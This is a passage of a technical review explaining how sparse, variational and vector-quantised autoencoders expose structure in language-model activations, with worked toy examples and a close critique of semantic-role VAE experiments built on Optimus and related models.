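# Sparse, variational and vector-quantised autoencoders as tools for finding structure in language-model representations

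## What the three autoencoders do and what structure is sought

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input from a restricted internal representation called the code. An encoder turns the input into the code, and a decoder turns the code back into a copy of the input. Training adjusts both parts to make the copy as close to the original as the restriction, called the bottleneck, allows. The network can make a good copy through the bottleneck only if the code uses regularities in the data, and researchers can then study the code to find those regularities. Without a bottleneck, the network could simply copy the input, and the code would be no easier to understand than the input itself.

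Work on language models mostly uses three kinds of bottleneck. The variational autoencoder (VAE), from Kingma and Welling's *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013), encodes each input as a probability distribution rather than a point. The vector-quantised autoencoder (VQ-VAE), from *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (2017), replaces the encoder's output with the nearest entry in a finite list of vectors called the codebook. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) usually has a code with many more coordinates than the input, but only a few of them can be nonzero at once.

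The input is often a vector from inside a language model. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector for each token, typically several thousand numbers, and passes it to the next layer. This vector is called the token's activation, or hidden state, at that layer. For the last word of "the dog chased the cat", it might encode that the word is a noun, that it names an animal, and that the animal is running away from something. Nobody can see this by looking at the numbers one at a time. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) noted in *Toy Models of Superposition* that single neurons in large language models rarely seem to match a clean property of the input. All three methods aim to produce a code that is easier to read than the raw vector.

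The activations are in the language model's own activation space, and the codes in the autoencoder's separate latent space.

### Building a generator, or examining a finished model

In most language VAEs, the autoencoder itself generates the text. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) describes Optimus, which joins BERT, a model that turns text into vectors, to GPT-2, a model that writes text. BERT encodes the whole sentence as a single vector, and GPT-2 rebuilds the sentence from only that vector and a start marker. A codebook version of T5, a model with one half for reading and one for writing, works similarly but replaces each token's vector with a codebook entry between the two halves. In both systems, the decoder receives information about the sentence only through the bottleneck, so a person can edit the sentence by editing the code.

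Most SAEs are instead used to study how an already trained language model works. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the activations from one layer, and train the SAE to reconstruct them approximately while the model stays frozen. This training requires no labels, and according to *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), it takes orders of magnitude less compute than training the language model.

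If a sentence VAE keeps the doers of actions in one region of its latent space, its training produced that order. The builder can use it to steer the generator, but it is weak evidence about how GPT-2 arranged meaning before the bottleneck was added. An SAE supports a claim about a model that already existed, so the claim can be false. The SAE might reconstruct the activations well using directions that play no part in the model's own computation. Faithfulness, meaning whether an explanation describes what the original model does, is therefore a much sharper question for SAEs than for VAEs.

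Researchers usually pair VAEs with generators and SAEs with finished models, but they have also fitted VAEs to stored activations and put codebooks inside a transformer's layers.

### One small vector, encoded by hand

Take an activation with only two numbers, (2, 1), and let each method encode it.

For vector quantisation, suppose the codebook holds (2, 2), (0, 1) and (3, 0). The squared distances from the input (2, 1) to these entries are 1, 4 and 2, so the method picks (2, 2) and keeps only the index of that entry. If the decoder outputs the entry unchanged, the result differs from the input by one unit in the second coordinate. A larger codebook would make such errors smaller. In practice, training also moves the entries towards the data, which requires extra terms in the objective.

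A sparse code rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of directions from a dictionary. Let the dictionary hold (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2, all of length one, and allow two of them at a time. Every pair can rebuild (2, 1) exactly:

| Directions in use | Weights | Sum of absolute weights |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2 | 1 and √2 | about 2.41 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2 and 1 | 3 |
| (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2 | −1 and 2√2 | about 3.83 |

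SAEs normally forbid negative weights, which rules out the code in the last row. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) does the same, formulating the underlying problem as squared error plus a sparsity penalty on a non-negative code. The two remaining codes are equally sparse, but one describes the vector as a little of the first direction plus some of the diagonal, and the other as two parts of the first direction and one of the second. Both reconstruct the vector perfectly, so reconstruction error does not distinguish them. An L1 penalty, which penalises the sum of absolute weights, selects the code whose sum is 2.41.

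The penalty also shrinks the copy. With a penalty of 0.1 per unit of weight, the best weights fall from 1 and 1.41 to about 0.97 and 1.38, and the copy becomes roughly (1.95, 0.98). An SAE's encoder computes all the weights in one pass, rather than searching through pairs as in this example. It multiplies the input by a matrix, adds a constant and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as setting negative results to zero. This is fast, but it may not give the best sparse code for the dictionary.

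A VAE's encoder produces a mean and a standard deviation for each coordinate of the code, and the decoder receives a random draw from that distribution. Suppose one coordinate carries the second number of (2, 1), with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. Most draws then fall between 0.8 and 1.2, which is precise enough to rebuild the number fairly well. The precision has a price. The objective charges for the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far this distribution lies from a fixed reference distribution, the prior. When the prior is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, Kingma and Welling's formula gives, for one coordinate,

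KL = ½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1),

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. Here that comes to ½(1 + 0.01 + 4.61 − 1), or about 2.31 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Half a nat of this pays for placing the mean away from zero and the remaining 1.81 for the narrowness of the distribution. A coordinate carrying the first number, with mean 2 and the same narrow spread, would cost 3.81.

A coordinate with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every input adds no penalty to the training loss, but it carries no information about the input, because the decoder receives noise from the same distribution every time. Training therefore keeps a coordinate informative only where that improves the reconstruction by more than the penalty it adds.

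### A cloud, a set of cells and a bundle of flat pieces

Each autoencoder's bottleneck gives its latent space a shape. *Bridging Compositional and Distributional Semantics* (Zhang, Carvalho and Freitas, 2025) compares the three methods by the shapes they produce, and much of the disagreement over which method suits language stems from these shapes.

A VAE learns a smooth code space. It encodes each input as a small probability distribution, and the KL term in the loss pulls these distributions towards the origin until they overlap. Because the decoder is trained on random samples from them, nearby codes have to decode to similar outputs. One can therefore decode points along a straight line between the codes of two sentences, in the hope of getting sensible sentences along the way. The drawback is that the space has no marked boundaries between concepts. The Gaussian prior is the same in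 every direction, so no direction stands for a particular concept unless the training data or extra supervision makes it do so.

Vector quantisation divides the space into cells, one around each codebook entry, and replaces every point in a cell with that entry before decoding. The resulting categories are sharp: with the codebook above, (2, 0.8) becomes (2, 2), but (2, 0.7) lies across a boundary and becomes (3, 0). Three entries can distinguish only three inputs if each input gets one entry. But a text has many tokens, and assigning an entry to each of five tokens allows 3⁵ = 243 different sequences. Any compositional power comes from combining entries in this way.

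An SAE's outputs lie on a union of low-dimensional subspaces. If the toy dictionary allowed only one active direction, the outputs would form three rays from the origin. With 1,000 directions and two active at a time, there are 499,500 possible pairs. Each pair gives its own flat piece, and together these pieces occupy very little of a space with thousands of dimensions. Because the weights cannot be negative, each piece is a wedge rather than a whole plane. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes the outputs as lying in a cone. Each direction is either active or inactive, and the strength of an active direction varies continuously.

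Hindupur and colleagues argue that every SAE design assumes something about how concepts are arranged in the activations, and is prone to miss concepts arranged differently. An SAE that sets negative values to zero assumes that a flat boundary can separate a concept from the rest. A TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of the largest values, assumes that concepts differ by angle and that each needs the same number of dimensions. VAEs and VQ-VAEs also make assumptions about structure. For example, a VQ-VAE will return discrete categories even from data that vary smoothly, so categories in its code are not by themselves evidence that the language model had any.

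### Features as directions

The case for SAEs rests on a particular guess about activations, the linear representation hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues call a representation linear if each feature, meaning a property of the input such as "mentions a dog", has its own direction in activation space. When several features are present, the activation is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature:

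activation = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

The W's are the directions and the x's are their strengths. Only this last step has to be linear, and working out from raw text whether a dog is present may take a lot of nonlinear computation. The standard example comes from word vectors, where king − man + woman is close to queen, as if one direction stood for gender and could be added to any word.

Researchers state the linear representation hypothesis in stronger and weaker forms. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) separate a strong version, on which all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak version, on which some are. A single counterexample refutes the strong version, but the weak version is very hard to refute because its defenders can always reply that it doesn't cover the feature in question. Lee and colleagues would prefer researchers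 to test one claim at a time, naming the model, layer, feature and data. They also ask researchers to distinguish between showing that a linear map can recover a feature from the activation and showing that the model uses the feature to produce its output. A probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, can show the first, but showing the second requires changing the activation and observing the output.

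If features are directions, a space with 4,000 dimensions can hold at most 4,000 mutually perpendicular features, and text surely involves more concepts than that. Under the superposition hypothesis, a model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap a little. The features then interfere with each other, because a measurement along one direction also picks up part of any feature whose direction overlaps with it.

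An example in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows when superposition works. Three features have directions of length one in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, with strength *t*, the readings along the three directions are *t*, −*t*/2 and −*t*/2. Setting negative readings to zero gives the correct values, *t*, 0 and 0, so three features fit into two dimensions. But if all three are active with equal strength, their directions cancel and the activation is (0, 0). An input with no active features gives the same activation, so no decoder can tell the two apart. Superposition works well only when few features are active together, which is also the condition that an SAE imposes on its code.

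The width a layer needs to store features also depends on how they are read back. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, consider a layer with *m* features, any *k* of which may be active at once. Reading them all back with a linear map requires a width that grows roughly as *k*² log *m*. A slower method, which searches for the code with the smallest sum of absolute weights, needs only about *k* log(*m*/*k*). Both widths grow only logarithmically with *m*, so a layer could in principle hold far more features than it has neurons. An SAE's encoder adds a constant and a simple nonlinearity to the linear map, but this does not reduce the required width much.

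In the table above, different sparse codes gave the same vector. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, use a condition that rules this out. If each code has *k* active directions, the code for an activation is unique when no set of 2*k* directions can cancel out, because the difference between two codes for the same activation involves at most 2*k* directions and sums to zero. The toy dictionary meets this condition for *k* = 1, since no two of its directions are parallel, but fails for *k* = 2, since four directions in a plane cannot be independent. Peng and colleagues also prove that, if activations are sparse sums and the data contain rich enough combinations, any smaller dictionary that still describes the activations exactly must sometimes activate at least twice as many directions. This is encouraging for SAEs, but it assumes that activations are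 sparse sums, which is the hypothesis that needs testing.

### What would count as compositional structure

A long list of features does not show how the features combine. In "The dog chased the cat", the dog is the doer, chasing is the action, and the cat is the thing acted on. These are semantic roles, and Zhang summarises this kind of analysis as who did what to whom. A code has compositional structure if it represents these parts of the sentence as separate parts. Zhang, Carvalho and Freitas give formal conditions for this.

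First, a simple map, preferably a linear one, must be able to read the parts out of the sentence's code, returning "dog" for the doer and "cat" for the thing acted on. The map should be simple because a powerful enough classifier could memorise which sentence goes with which code and look up the answer.

Replacing one part with another should also shift the code by about the same vector in any context. If changing "the dog chased the cat" to "the fox chased the cat" adds some vector to the code, then adding that vector to the code of "the dog saw the bird" should give approximately the code of "the fox saw the bird". Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) express the same idea with images in *From superposition to sparse codes*. In their example, the difference between a pink ball and a ball should match the difference between a pink elephant and an elephant, so that "pink" is one direction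 whatever it applies to.

Finally, changing one part should leave the others unchanged. If we set the doer to "fox" and decode, the result should be "the fox chased the cat" and not "the fox ate the hen". Zhang and colleagues set a minimum probability that the edit succeeds and a maximum distance that the other parts may drift. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar definition for single concepts, taken from Park and colleagues, in which adding a concept's direction makes that attribute more likely without affecting the others. A code that keeps its factors of meaning in separate places is usually called disentangled, and it makes such edits much easier.

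A code can have some of these properties without the others. A codebook with one entry for every sentence would let a lookup table recover every role, but it would have no reusable shifts. A code might also pass the tests of reading and shifting but fail when edited, if the decoder was trained on so many sentences about foxes in henhouses that changing the doer also changes the rest of the sentence.

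Word order is a harder test for an additive code, because addition ignores order. If the code of a sentence were the sum of the codes of its words, "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" would have the same code. An additive code can tell them apart only if its features combine word and role, such as "dog as doer" and "dog as thing acted on". The linear representation hypothesis allows such features, since it doesn't specify what the features are. But an SAE could then learn unrelated directions for the dog that chases and the dog that is chased, and its dictionary would not record that both directions represent a dog.

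## Semantic roles in a variational autoencoder for sentences

An additive code needs features that join a word to a role to distinguish "the dog chased the cat" from "the cat chased the dog". Yingji Zhang, Danilo Carvalho and André Freitas, of the University of Manchester, tried to build such features into a VAE for whole sentences. They relied on Kingma and Welling's 2013 training objective, a sentence model from 2015 and a much larger one from 2020.

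### Where the VAE objective comes from

A VAE is a model of how sentences arise. It draws a code z from the prior p(z), and the decoder then produces a sentence x with probability p(x|z). The probability of a sentence is therefore an average over all possible codes:

p(x) = ∫ p(x|z) p(z) dz

Training should make this probability high for real sentences, but nobody can compute the integral when the decoder is a large neural network. The encoder offers a way round it by supplying q(z|x), a guess at which codes could have produced the sentence. By Bayes's rule, p(x) = p(x|z)p(z)/p(z|x) for any code z. Taking logarithms, adding and subtracting log q(z|x), and averaging over codes drawn from q gives

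log p(x) = E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x)).

The last term is the KL divergence between the encoder's approximation and the true distribution of codes for that sentence. Its value is unknown, but a KL divergence is never negative, so the other two terms together can't exceed log p(x). They form the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, which training maximises. E[log p(x|z)] rewards good reconstruction, and KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) is the penalty for information that the previous section's worked example computed by hand.

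Training adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would alter the error, but the encoder affects the error only through a random draw. Reparameterisation solves this by writing the draw as z = μ + σε, where ε comes from a standard normal distribution that does not depend on the encoder. If μ is 1, σ is 0.1 and ε is 0.5, then z is 1.05. With ε fixed, a small increase in μ raises z by the same amount, and a small increase in σ raises z by half that increase. The error signal can therefore pass back through z to both μ and σ.

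### Why the space is smooth, and how far that goes

Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) applied this objective to sentences in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*. Without the KL term, the encoder would shrink every σ towards zero and give each sentence its own isolated spot. The KL term keeps the codes wide enough to overlap, which produces the smoothness described earlier. A Gaussian prior also has no holes, because any point on the straight line between two codes is at least as probable under the prior as the less probable of the two.

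This makes interpolation reasonable. Bowman and colleagues decoded points along the line z(t) = (1 − t)z₁ + t z₂. An ordinary autoencoder produced "horses are to buy any groceries" between a sentence about buying groceries and one about horses. The VAE went from "he was silent for a long moment" to "it was my turn" through "it was quiet for a moment" and "it was dark and cold", all grammatical.

The prior is a weaker justification for vector arithmetic. In a smooth space, adding a small vector makes a small change, but the same vector may not make the same kind of change elsewhere. A sum can also land outside the region covered in training. For example, two independent draws from a standard Gaussian in 32 dimensions each have a length of about 5.7, but their sum has a length of about 8. Averages are safer because they stay between the two codes.

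Sentences with nearby codes do not necessarily have similar meanings. The codes in the 2015 model mostly captured the number of words and their parts of speech, with some topic information. "The pain was unbearable" and "the thought made me smile" could have similar codes.

### Posterior collapse

Bowman and colleagues had trouble getting the model to use the code at all. Their decoder was an LSTM, a recurrent network then dominant in language modelling, and during training it received the true previous words when predicting each new one. A decoder hardly needs a code to predict "moment" after "he was silent for a long". Early in training the code is mostly noise, so the decoder learns to rely on the previous words instead. A code that the decoder ignores doesn't improve the reconstruction but still adds to the KL term, so training pushes the encoder to output the prior for every sentence.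 The KL then drops to zero and almost no error signal reaches the encoder, so the model stays in this state, which researchers call posterior collapse.

Most training runs ended this way until Bowman and colleagues made two changes. They started the weight of the KL term at zero and gradually raised it to one, a method called KL annealing. They also replaced some of the previous words with a blank token, which made the decoder depend more on the code.

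Even so, the code carried little information. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text, the LSTM alone had a loss of 100 nats per test sentence. The VAE's loss was 101, of which the KL accounted for 2. That is less than the KL of the single coordinate in the earlier example, and enough to pick out one of about seven alternatives. Weakening the decoder by hiding all previous words made the code more informative. The KL rose to 15, and the VAE's loss was 125, compared with 135 for an LSTM under the same restriction. But samples from a decoder of this kind were no longer plausible English.

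### Joining BERT to GPT-2

*Optimus* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2020) replaced the small recurrent networks with pretrained BERT (110 million parameters) and GPT-2 (117 million). BERT places a special token at the start of every sentence, and a matrix turns that token's final hidden state into the code.

GPT-2 had no input for such a code, so Li and colleagues added two. One matrix turns the code into an extra memory vector for each of GPT-2's layers. Each token has access to this vector through attention, the operation that passes information between tokens. Another matrix adds the code to every token's embedding before the first layer. Used alone, the memory vectors worked much better than the embedding method, perhaps because they make the code available at every layer. Using both worked slightly better still.

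A model with a decoder as strong as GPT-2 might collapse even more readily than one with an LSTM. Li and colleagues trained on about two million Wikipedia sentences in ten cycles. They kept the KL term off for the first half of each cycle, raised its weight to one over the next quarter and held it there for the last. They also replaced each coordinate's KL with max(λ, KL), where λ is a small constant. Reducing a coordinate's KL below λ doesn't lower the loss, so the KL term stops pushing out the information that remains. Raising λ from 0.05 to 0.10 increased the codes' information about Penn Treebank sentences from 3.78 to 4.29. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model chooses between at each step, worsened slightly from 23.58 to 23.66.

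### Sentences as intersections of regions

Optimus gave the Manchester group a sentence code that they could edit, but nothing in its training separated the doer from the action. Zhang, Carvalho and Freitas (2022), in *Quasi-symbolic Semantic Geometry over Transformer-based Variational AutoEncoder*, describe a sentence as a set of role-content pairs. The paper appeared at the CoNLL conference in 2025, and Zhang's thesis of 2026 extends it. For "animals require oxygen for survival", the pairs are

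(doer: animals) ⊕ (action: require) ⊕ (thing acted on: oxygen) ⊕ (purpose: survival).

Each pair binds a word to its role, and ⊕ joins the pairs into the meaning of the sentence.

The proposal gives each role-filler pair a region of the latent space. The region for "doer: animals", for example, contains the codes of all sentences in which animals do something. A sentence's code lies where the regions of all its pairs intersect. Regions for different roles therefore have to overlap, or no sentence could have both a doer and an action. Regions for different fillers of the same role, such as "action: causes" and "action: means", should not overlap.

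Zhang and colleagues take each region to be a convex cone, a set of vectors that contains every weighted sum of its members whose weights are non-negative. If two sentences share a pair, both codes lie in that pair's cone, and so do their sum and every point on the line between them. Adding or interpolating the codes should therefore preserve the shared pair, but subtracting one from the other may not, because subtraction uses a negative weight. Convexity also connects the proposal to the reading test from the previous section, because a flat boundary can always separate two convex regions that don't overlap.

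### A prior that depends on the roles

To encourage this arrangement, Zhang and colleagues changed the prior. In a standard VAE, all sentences share one Gaussian centred on the origin. Here a small network reads the sequence of role labels, such as doer–action–thing acted on, and outputs a mean μᵣ and standard deviation σᵣ for each coordinate. The encoder reads the words and the labels together. For one coordinate, the charge becomes

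KL = ½[(μ − μᵣ)²/σᵣ² + σ²/σᵣ² − ln(σ²/σᵣ²) − 1],

which reduces to the earlier formula when μᵣ is 0 and σᵣ is 1. Sentences with the same sequence of roles now have a common centre, and the model pays for moving away from that centre rather than from the origin. The training keeps the cyclical KL weight and the threshold from Optimus.

The prior depends only on which roles occur and in what order. "Animals require oxygen" and "plants require water" have the same role sequence, so they have the same prior. Any separation between animals and plants has to come from reconstructing the words.

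The sentences come from two overlapping collections of elementary science explanations, WorldTree (11,430 sentences, averaging about nine words) and EntailmentBank (5,134 sentences, averaging about ten). A typical sentence is "an automobile is a kind of vehicle". An automatic tool assigned the role labels. Every sentence has a verb and nearly all have a thing acted on or described, but only 32 per cent have a doer in the strict sense. The autoencoder's code has 32 coordinates.

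### Editing a sentence with a decision tree

Zhang and colleagues edit a sentence by moving its code from one region to another. To change "causes" to "means", they encode many sentences with each verb and train a decision tree to tell the two groups apart. Each branch point in the tree tests a single coordinate, such as whether coordinate 21 is at most −0.035. They then find the shortest path through the tree from a "causes" leaf to a "means" leaf, change the coordinates tested along that path one at a time so that the code meets the conditions for the "means" leaf, and decode the result.

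The edits below show how differently this can turn out:

| Change | Starting sentence | First sentence with the new verb | Last sentence on the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| causes to means | fire causes chemical change | fire means chemical change | fire is corrosive |
| means to causes | winter means cold environmental temperature | drought causes natural disasters | winter causes weather patterns |

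The edit to the fire sentence succeeds at the eighth step, where only the verb differs from the original sentence. An earlier step produces "smoke can cause harm to organisms", and changes after the eighth step ruin the result. In the winter sentence, the doer and the thing acted on have both changed by the time the new verb appears. "Winter" returns at the end, but the cold temperature doesn't.

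Out of 100 sentences with "causes", 71 had "means" after the edit. The count includes any edit that produced the right verb, even if it also turned winter into drought. A local edit, as defined in the previous section, must also keep the other parts fixed, but Zhang and colleagues give only examples of this, not a rate. They also don't report how often random changes of the same size would change the verb, which would be a useful comparison.

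The accuracy of the decision trees gives a rough measure of how separate the regions are. It was 0.87 for "causes" against "means" and 0.95 for "water" against "something" as the thing acted on. The second figure is weaker evidence of separation than it looks, because recall, the share of a class that the tree finds, was only 0.48. A tree that misses about half of one class can be right 95 per cent of the time only if that class makes up at most about a tenth of the sentences, so always guessing the other class would have scored about 0.9 or more.

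Accuracy was 0.58 for distinguishing conditional sentences ("if something receives sunlight…") from simple ones. This is odd, because the two kinds differ in role structure, which is what the prior received. The difference might still be present in a form that is hard to capture with questions about single coordinates, but the result gives little reason to think the prior separated the two kinds.

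### Sums, paths and clusters

The arithmetic results broadly follow the prediction. Adding the codes of "animals require food for survival" and "animals require warmth for survival" and decoding nearby points gave sentences such as "animals produce milk" and "animals require shelter to survive". All of these sentences kept "animals" as the doer, but not all kept the verb "require". Subtracting "the water is warm" from "water vapor is invisible" gave sentences about quartz and igneous rocks. Across all sentence pairs with a matching role, addition kept the shared content more often than subtraction did.

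However, Zhang reports in the thesis that some role-content pairs were preserved after addition less than half the time, and suggests that the corpus has too few examples of them. The contrast with subtraction is also only a weak test of whether the regions are cones. Subtracting one similar code from another removes most of what they share, so the topic would probably drift even if the regions had another shape. When researchers add the codes of two unrelated sentences, Optimus often loses the content of both, but a codebook model in *Improving Semantic Control in Discrete Latent Spaces with Transformer Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024) kept more of it.

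Interpolation worked when the sentences had the same form. The path from "a beach ball is a kind of container" to "an atom is a kind of particle" passed through sentences about a balloon, a magnet and a neutron, all of which kept "is a kind of". But a path from a simple sentence about protons to a conditional one about atoms produced "1 in 6000 is equal to 27 in 10 years". Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a gap between clusters. The new prior permits such gaps because it has a separate Gaussian for each role sequence, and no KL term penalises the encoder for leaving the space between them empty. Separating the roles may have removed some of the smoothness that motivated the VAE.

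Plots of the codes are harder to interpret. In the original data, the role-content pairs did not form clear clusters. Zhang and colleagues then generated neighbours of each code and kept only those with the same role and content. The enlarged set did form clusters, but adding many close neighbours around existing points, filtered in this way, would make almost any space look more clustered.

### Pulling the roles further apart

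Because the regions overlapped, Zhang tried another approach, which *Learning Disentangled Semantic Spaces of Explanations via Invertible Neural Networks* (2023) also describes. Zhang trained an ordinary autoencoder made of BERT and GPT-2, froze it, and added an invertible neural network, which maps each sentence vector to a new vector and can map it back exactly. The network has ten blocks. In the usual design, a block leaves part of the vector unchanged and uses that part to calculate how to shift and rescale the rest. Because the unchanged part is still available afterwards, the block can recalculate the shift and rescaling and undo them.

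If h is the autoencoder's vector and T the invertible network, training without labels maximises

log p(h) = log N(T(h); 0, I) + log |det T′(h)|.

N(T(h); 0, I) is the density of a standard Gaussian at the new vector, so it pulls vectors towards the origin. The determinant measures how much the network stretches space around h, and it prevents the network from mapping every vector to one point. In the version with labels, each role-content pair has a Gaussian with its own centre and a variance of 0.4. The vector for a sentence with animals as the doer moves towards the "doer: animals" centre. To enlarge the training set, Zhang averaged the codes of two sentences that shared a pair, varied the result, decoded it and kept the sentences that still had the pair.

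Zhang then trained simple classifiers to tell apart four doers (human, animal, plant and something) and four verbs (are, cause, is and require). Their accuracies were:

| Task | Classifier | Optimus | Invertible network without labels | Invertible network with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doers | Nearest neighbours | 0.972 | 0.938 | 0.979 |
| Doers | Naive Bayes | 0.934 | 0.958 | 0.978 |
| Doers | Support vector machine | 0.970 | 0.972 | 0.980 |
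| Verbs | Nearest neighbours | 0.911 | 0.869 | 0.922 |
| Verbs | Naive Bayes | 0.865 | 0.873 | 0.903 |
| Verbs | Support vector machine | 0.902 | 0.905 | 0.910 |

The labelled network scores highest in every row, but often by only about one percentage point over Optimus. The largest gains are for naive Bayes, which treats the coordinates as independent within each class, a structure that the labelled training also imposes. The network seems mainly to have made the groups more regular, since the other classifiers could already tell them apart in Optimus.

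Tidier groups did help with interpolation. Between "humans require freshwater for survival" and "animals require food to survive", Optimus produced "humans make food for themselves by eating", while the labelled network kept "require" at every step. Zhang also measured smoothness on 200 sentence pairs, dividing the direct distance between two sentences by the total length of the path, so a higher score means a straighter path. The labelled network scored 0.282 and Optimus 0.220. The BERT–GPT-2 autoencoder, which has no Gaussian prior, scored 0.259, higher than Optimus, which counts against the claim that the prior makes paths smooth. Bowman and colleagues had seen a clear advantage for the VAE, but they used much smaller networks and judged the paths differently.

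Labels didn't always help. When Zhang decoded 100 vectors from the "doer: animals" group, 86 per cent of the sentences kept that pair with the labelled network and 89 per cent with the unlabelled one.

### Could a model find the roles without labels?

Both methods depend on role labels, and a theorem explains why some help of this kind is necessary. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove that if data come from several independent factors, there are infinitely many ways to transform those factors so that every new coordinate depends on every old one, without changing the overall distribution.

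Suppose that one coordinate, a, determined the doer and another, b, the action, each with an independent standard normal distribution. Define

u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2.

The variables u and v are also independent and standard normal. A decoder that first converts u and v back into a and b would produce exactly the same sentences with the same probabilities. Yet changing u alone changes both the doer and the action. Someone who sees only the sentences can't tell which pair of coordinates is the right one, however many sentences they have. The theorem also covers other distributions with independent factors, including uniform ones, which a rotation would alter.

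Locatello and colleagues leave open the possibility of disentanglement, since real data may have structure that a suitable model can exploit, but the researcher has to supply assumptions about both the data and the model. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets. The random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the well-disentangled models without labels.

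The theorem doesn't apply to a model trained with role labels, because the model no longer learns from sentences alone. How far the labels determine the representation depends on what they specify. The role-conditioned prior depends on whether a sentence has a doer, but not on who the doer is, so it doesn't directly encourage the model to separate animals from plants. The centres of its Gaussians are also learned. If the Gaussians are equally wide in all directions, one could rotate all the centres and codes together and undo the rotation in the decoder, and the model would fit equally well. Labels for role sequences therefore don't determine what each coordinate means.

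The cone proposal is compatible with this, since a rotated cone is still a cone. It requires less than disentanglement in Locatello and colleagues' sense, in which each factor has its own coordinate. The published edits suggest that the model didn't achieve this stronger kind. A VAE uses all its coordinates for every sentence, and coordinates 0 and 21 appear on the paths for changing the verb, the thing acted on and the form of the sentence. The invertible network gets more direct supervision, because its labels specify both the role and the content. But since it was trained to separate these groups, their separation shows that the training worked and isn't a discovery about language.

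### Short sentences and a purpose-built generator

Roles are unusually easy to find in this corpus because topic, word order and role nearly always go together in sentences such as "a seed is a part of a plant". When Zhang and colleagues sorted the codes into 20 clusters and described each by hand, the descriptions were mostly topics and templates, such as astronomy, or animals and plants in the form "is a kind of". The codes for "doer: animals" might therefore form a region largely because their sentences share a topic and a template.

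One experiment in the thesis partly addresses this. Zhang compared sentences containing the word "animal" in three different roles, and even in Optimus, classifiers could identify the role with F1 scores (a combination of precision and recall) between 0.928 and 0.960. The labelled network raised these scores by about one point or less. The codes therefore distinguish more than the presence of a word. But animals that do something tend to appear in sentences like "animals require food", and animals in other roles in sentences like "a rabbit is a kind of animal", so a classifier could succeed by recognising the template. Pairs such as "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" would be a better test, because both sentences have the same words and template. It is also unclear from the thesis how the method would handle complex clauses and idioms.

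Even a perfect result on such pairs would not show whether GPT-2's own activation space had anything like a "doer: animals" region before this training, because the researchers built the space they were studying.

### Newer language models

Retraining the whole decoder became less practical as language models grew. *LlaMaVAE* (2023) kept most of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA fixed and tuned only its input and output layers, for one pass through the data. In *LangVAE and LangSpace* (2025), Carvalho, Zhang and colleagues froze both language models and trained only the connecting parts. Their software uses the key-value cache, where a transformer stores results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. A learned matrix turns the sentence code into extra cache entries, and the decoder attends to these as if they came from earlier text. For decoders with three to seven billion parameters,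 this reduced the number of trained parameters by more than 95 per cent on average, and training took at most about four and a half hours on two graphics processors.

Carvalho and colleagues combined three encoders with four decoders (GPT-2, Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and Mistral) and trained each combination with and without role labels on about 12,500 EntailmentBank sentences. They scored reconstruction with BLEU, which measures the overlap of word sequences between the copy and the original. The oldest pair, BERT and GPT-2, achieved the best score, 0.84, with role labels, and scored 0.76 without them. Labels worsened reconstruction in the three combinations that used Mistral and improved it in all the others. The 200 test sentences included some from the training set, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the models reconstruct unfamiliar sentences.

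The role labels did not consistently improve disentanglement. For BERT with Llama, two of the three measures improved and the third got worse. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study by Locatello and colleagues, also found that the measures don't always agree on what counts as disentangled. However, in plots for BERT and Llama, sentences about water were further from sentences about animals when the encoder received the labels.

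Carvalho and colleagues also trained a model with Llama 3.1 on about a million dictionary definitions. On the path from "a primary schooler" to "a college student", it produced "a primary school", "a junior school", "a high school", "a college" and "a student". The level of education rises steadily, as one would hope from a smooth space, but the first four phrases describe institutions instead of people.

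## Discrete word codes in a T5 autoencoder

The VAEs of the previous section compress a whole sentence into one vector, so changing the doer can easily alter the action too. In 2024 the Manchester group introduced T5VQVAE in *Improving Semantic Control in Discrete Latent Spaces with Transformer Quantized Variational Autoencoders*. The model keeps a separate vector for each token but allows only vectors from a codebook. Chapter 7 of Zhang's thesis repeats the experiments.

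### Training a codebook

The encoder turns an input x into a vector z. The method then finds the nearest of the codebook's K entries,

k = argminⱼ ‖z − eⱼ‖,

and passes eₖ to the decoder. This lookup causes a problem for training. A small change in z usually leaves the nearest entry the same, so the derivative of the lookup is zero and the encoder would learn nothing from the reconstruction error.

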